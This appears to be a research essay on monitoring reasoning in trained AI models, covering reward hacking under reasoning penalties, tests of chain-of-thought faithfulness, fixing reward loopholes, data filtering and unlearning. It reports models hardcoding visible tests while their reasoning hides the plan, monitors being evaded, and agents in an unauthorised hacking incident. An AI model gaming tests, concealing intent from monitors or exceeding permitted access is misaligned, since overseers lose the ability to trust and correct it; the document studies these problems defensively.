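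The models that hacked had learned to stall in their reasoning. In one run, the reasoning in all 128 attempts sampled at the end of training began with a stated plan to read the test cases carefully, yet 119 of the 120 hacks hardcoded the visible test.

Zhou and Tao also tried a probe, which failed for a different reason. It had worked when they applied it at the end of the program, but during training they applied it after an added question about truthfulness. Its score was almost zero from the first recorded step, and all three runs ended with at least 95% hacks. Testing the monitor on known hacks before training, in exactly the form used during training, should reveal this kind of fault.

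These results come from one small model and one set of problems, and three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The anchor to the starting policy was weak (β = 0.0001). The penalty compared attempts with one another, so a group whose attempts all stalled equally received no penalty, which made low scores easy to get. The runs stopped after 120 steps, and one began hacking only at step 96, so the better runs might also have begun hacking with more training.

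### A sequence of tests

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on tasks whose tests have a flaw, and penalises reasoning in which a judge finds a plan to exploit the flaw. By the end of training, the judge flags 1% of attempts. The company wants to know whether the cheating has stopped. The figures in this example are invented.

The company should first measure cheating without using the judge. It runs hidden tests and finds that 22% of the programs pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. Some of these failures may be honest mistakes, but the 1% figure already looks doubtful.

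Even if the company had found no such programs among 128, the true rate could still have been about 2.3%, because at that rate a sample of this size would contain none 5% of the time. Hidden tests can also miss cheating. Zhou and Tao point out that a program that hardcodes enough cases would pass theirs.

The company then runs three judges that played no part in training. One receives only the reasoning and flags 3% of attempts, one receives only the program and flags 16%, and one receives both and flags 17%. Adding the reasoning to the program therefore raises the share of attempts flagged by only one percentage point. Davies and Bearman recommend that AI companies publish this comparison for each new model. They add that a small difference can mean either that the reasoning has become uninformative or that monitoring of actions has improved.

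A fresh monitor is more informative when it detects something than when it doesn't. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, a new classifier could still predict race after the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance. But in Wong and colleagues' experiments, judges not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the training judge. A monitor that has access to different information, such as the program itself, is therefore a better choice than another judge that reads the same text.

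One test is to have a second model paraphrase the assistant's reasoning, then have the assistant write its program from the paraphrase. If the assistant now solves fewer problems, it may have been relying on the exact words. The company should also run the same test on a model that never had the penalty, because a clumsy paraphrase can damage honest reasoning too.

If neither the success rate nor the cheating rate changes, a long hidden calculation is unlikely, although Roger and Greenblatt found that a paraphrase can let a few hidden bits through. The test doesn't rule out euphemisms, which survive a good paraphrase, or a plan that the assistant never wrote down.

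The company next replaces the assistant's reasoning with honest reasoning about the same problem. The assistant cheats as often as before, so its decision to cheat doesn't seem to depend on what it wrote. If cheating had fallen sharply, the text would have mattered, as the inserted letters did in the coin experiment.

A model may need its reasoning text even if a monitor can't learn anything useful from it, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates. In one case that Davies and Bearman describe, the model needs the extra computation it does while writing, but the words don't reflect that computation. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length helps to show whether the model needs the words themselves. If performance holds up, the model needed only the extra computation.

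A related test adds a cue to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue when it changes the answer. Yan and Hewitt warn that this can make monitoring look too easy, because the reasoning often mentions the cue and a monitor can simply match it to the prompt. A model that passes this test may still not mention a flaw in the reward that no prompt describes.

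Finally, the company trains the assistant on the same tasks without the penalty, and again with the flaw in the tests repaired. Wong and colleagues used both kinds of comparison.

| Run | Pass visible tests, fail hidden ones | Flagged by the original judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests, penalty | 22% | 1% |
| Flawed tests, no penalty | 60% | 45% |
| Repaired tests, no penalty | 4% | 0% |

The last row gives an estimate of honest mistakes. Subtracting it leaves 18% cheating with the penalty and 56% without. If every flag is correct, the judge misses cheating in 17% of attempts with the penalty and 11% without. The penalty therefore reduced cheating by about two thirds but increased the amount the judge misses.

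Yan and Hewitt make a similar correction for honest errors. One of their models, gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs that passed only some of the tests 67% of the time after training on a flawed reward, and 15% of the time after training on the correct one. They attribute only the difference, about 78% of the apparent hacks, to the flawed reward.

The company should repeat each kind of run with several seeds, because Zhou and Tao found that the seed alone could decide the outcome. They calculate that if the model hacked in all three runs with one monitor and in none of the three with another, the p-value would still be 0.1, too high for most researchers to call the difference significant. The same split with four runs of each would give a p-value of about 0.03.

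Together, the results suggest that the penalty removed some of the cheating and that the assistant still does the rest without mentioning it. They show no sign of coded language. A stricter judge would find little more in the reasoning, so the company would do better to fix the tests that allow the cheating.

Few published assessments go this far. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a comprehensive set of tests for whether a model's reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers.

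### Removing the goblins

OpenAI's trouble with goblins shows the difference between blocking words and removing the reason a model uses them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. The goblin mentions fit this definition well and weren't a disguise for anything.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company later found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

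The reward for playful style applied only to the Nerdy setting, but goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without that setting. OpenAI attributes the spread partly to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and developers then used answers written by the model as examples for further training.

OpenAI responded in two ways. In Codex, it added the instruction not to mention creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people noticed the instruction after GPT-5.5 came out. An instruction like this is quick to add, but it works only in the product that contains it and doesn't remove the model's tendency to mention creatures. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

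The other response was to address the cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it knew that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the setting was therefore not enough, and the training data may have carried the habit into the new model. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes, so we can't tell how completely they worked.

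The part of a reward that spreads a preference can be quite small. For *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers used judges with different preferences to score a model's outputs, and the preferences passed to the model through the scores. They then split one judge's reward in two:

r = c + α · s

Here c is the average of the two judges' scores and s is half the difference between them. With α = 1, this is the judge's ordinary reward. With α = 0, the model learned the format of the task but not the preference, although s made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. This suggests that a developer who can identify the unwanted part of a reward may be able to remove it and keep the rest. The researchers tested this in only two settings and knew which preference to look for.

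### Closing the loophole

When a model cheats because its training rewards cheating, the most direct remedy is to correct the reward. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, training on the correct reward instead of the flawed one eliminated rule-breaking on two of the three tasks and made it much rarer on the third.

Repairing a task can also reduce cheating by a model that is already trained. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use software tools, with and without extra protection around the tests and files. The protection reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts. The agents' success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so most of their success hadn't depended on cheating.

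The difficulty is finding the loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a dedicated "hack agent" to attack the training tasks. The developers fixed what it found and ran it again, until it could no longer find an exploit in any of them. This shows that the tasks were safe from that agent, but a model that trains on them for a long time may find an exploit the agent missed.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) shows how much work is involved. Its developers audited their tasks before training but describe the training itself as the real test. During the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of task code. Some tasks leaked the answer. One public set of programming tasks included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct repair in the project's version history. Other tasks had different faults, such as a missing problem statement.

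Sometimes developers can't close a loophole but can detect every use of it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could cheat only by editing a file, so a program that compared the files before and after caught every case, whatever the model wrote about it. Penalising those edits also reduced cheating on other programming tests. On HumanEval, for example, a larger penalty lowered the rate from 38% to 15%. This fits the earlier argument that a penalty favours a nearby substitute only if the monitor misses some cases.

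### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove material before a model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They used a public set of questions about related but less dangerous topics as a stand-in for that knowledge.

Their filter used a word list to pick out documents containing at least two suspicious terms, then a small classifier to judge whether those documents belonged to the forbidden subject. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list had picked out, about 8–9% of documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text.

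Word lists perform badly as penalties during training, but they are better suited to filtering documents beforehand. The people who wrote the documents didn't know about the filter, so they didn't choose their words to avoid it. The model also gets no reward for finding a synonym, because the filtering is finished before training begins.

To check the result, O'Brien and colleagues first removed questions that other models could answer from the multiple-choice options alone. Always picking the longest option scored 46% on the original test, compared with about 25% for random guessing. When they left the options out of the prompt, the filtered models did no better than chance.

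The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when the subject comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers continued training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which did not affect the filtered models. This is strong evidence that the filtered models mostly lacked the knowledge, whereas circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

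The full two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. But a developer has to train a new model to benefit from it, and removing 8–9% of the documents might have effects that standard tests don't measure.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. In the blender example, removing every mention of the overheating motor from the training data wouldn't help if the shop gave the assistant the product file.

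O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works better for knowledge than for tendencies such as writing abusive text. Precise facts appear in few documents, but a model can pick up a tendency from many sources. In two other studies they discuss, models trained on data with harmful content filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. One proposed explanation is that a model needs to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

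The evidence on tendencies is mixed, however. In *Countdown-Code*, researchers removed every example of cheating from the material the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, although the loophole was still open. We would expect this if training is slow to strengthen behaviour that is rare at the start. The model might still have found the loophole by chance in a longer run.

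*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a contrary result. Student models learned from answers written by a teacher model with an unusual habit, such as flattery. Filtering out the answers that displayed the habit made no significant difference to how often the students later confessed to it. The remaining answers apparently carried traces of the habit that the filter missed. If so, deleting every sentence about goblins might not remove the playful style that produced those sentences.

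### Unlearning and distillation

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove an ability from an existing one. These methods, called unlearning, adjust the model until it performs badly on the unwanted material but still well on everything else.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model has lost an ability once it stops showing it. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and a comparison model on English alone, treating Korean as the unwanted ability. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages. After this training, the two models behaved almost identically.

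The researchers then trained both models on Korean text. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted abilities, gave the same result. The bilingual model had stopped using Korean but still had most of what it needed to use it, a difference from the English-only model that a test of outputs alone would not have revealed.

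Starting from a new network worked much better. Lee and colleagues applied one of three unlearning methods to a model, then trained a randomly initialised network to imitate it, a process called distillation. The new network relearned the unwanted ability far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. It had copied the first model's outputs, which no longer showed the ability, but not its internal structure.

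To reduce the cost, they also tried damaging the old model instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · random noise

The weights are the numbers a network learns in training. α sets how much noise replaces them, from none at α = 0 to completely at α = 1, and β sets the size of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged network. A higher α makes the removal more durable but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

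The method worked less well in a more realistic test, which used a two-billion-parameter Google model and questions about biological weapons and cyberweapons. It made the unwanted knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame too little training, since they repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on.

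Distillation removes a concept only if the teacher model's outputs no longer convey it. If the shop's assistant has learned to call a faulty blender "best for occasional use", a new model trained on its replies will learn the same euphemism. Some student models have picked up their teachers' habits, which suggests that distillation can pass on subtler traits too. A developer should therefore test the teacher for disguised ways of conveying the concept before distilling it.

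### Whether to penalise reasoning text

OpenAI advises against strong pressure on reasoning, partly because its coding agent kept cheating under a penalty but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI also reports that advanced reasoning models often state their intentions very clearly in their chains of thought. Penalizing those statements would deprive developers of evidence they can get in few other ways.

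Davies and Bearman give the example of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents took part in unauthorised hacking involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if the monitor had been running. That would be true only if the agents' reasoning still revealed what they were doing.

Companies still have good reasons to want some control over this text. Competitors can train their own models on reasoning, and it can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Customers may also have to pay for and wait through pages of repetition, or be unable to read text that switches between languages.

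Developers can deal with some of these problems without training the model on its reasoning. They can hide the raw reasoning and show customers a filtered summary. Davies and Bearman propose giving the raw reasoning only to qualified outsiders, such as government bodies and accredited researchers. Several companies have already done something similar by sharing it with METR for a risk assessment.

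A summary doesn't make the original reasoning shorter or easier to read, so a developer may still want to train for brevity and readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that rewarding short reasoning can remove information that a monitor needs, even if the model can do without it. Even a length limit that has nothing to do with cheating can therefore make cheating harder to detect.

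The risk depends on what the penalty targets. Zhou and Tao cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who distinguish penalties on reasoning that conflict with the reward for the answer from those that don't. If cheating raises the reward but mentioning it in the reasoning is penalised, the model can score higher by cheating without mentioning it. A penalty on goblins in the reasoning creates no such conflict, because an answer can score just as well without them. Developers might reasonably allow the second kind of penalty and avoid the first, but they would have to know which behaviour their rewards reinforce, and a loophole they haven't found could create a conflict.

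Some researchers think leaving the reasoning alone is too passive. *Monitorability Is Trainable* argues that developers should train models to produce informative reasoning, just as they train them to behave well, because ordinary rewards don't encourage models to preserve details that matter only to a monitor. Its method restored much of the monitorability that models had lost through compression or pressure from a monitor, and also improved undamaged models. Anwar and colleagues had some success with a reward for mutual information between reasoning and output. These methods still optimise the reasoning, so developers would need to check them against actual behaviour, for the same reason that they can't trust a monitor used in training.

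A company may penalise reasoning by accident even when it intends not to, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work would have uncovered Anthropic's largest error when it first affected earlier models, and that in a couple of weeks one person could have built a fairly reliable process for catching such errors. This work would have cost much less than retraining the model.

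Redwood also thinks that penalising reasoning mostly makes a model less likely to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write down, and does less to improve its ability to think without writing. If so, complicated plans should remain visible for longer than simple ones. But the ability to think without writing can grow for other reasons, and Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor.
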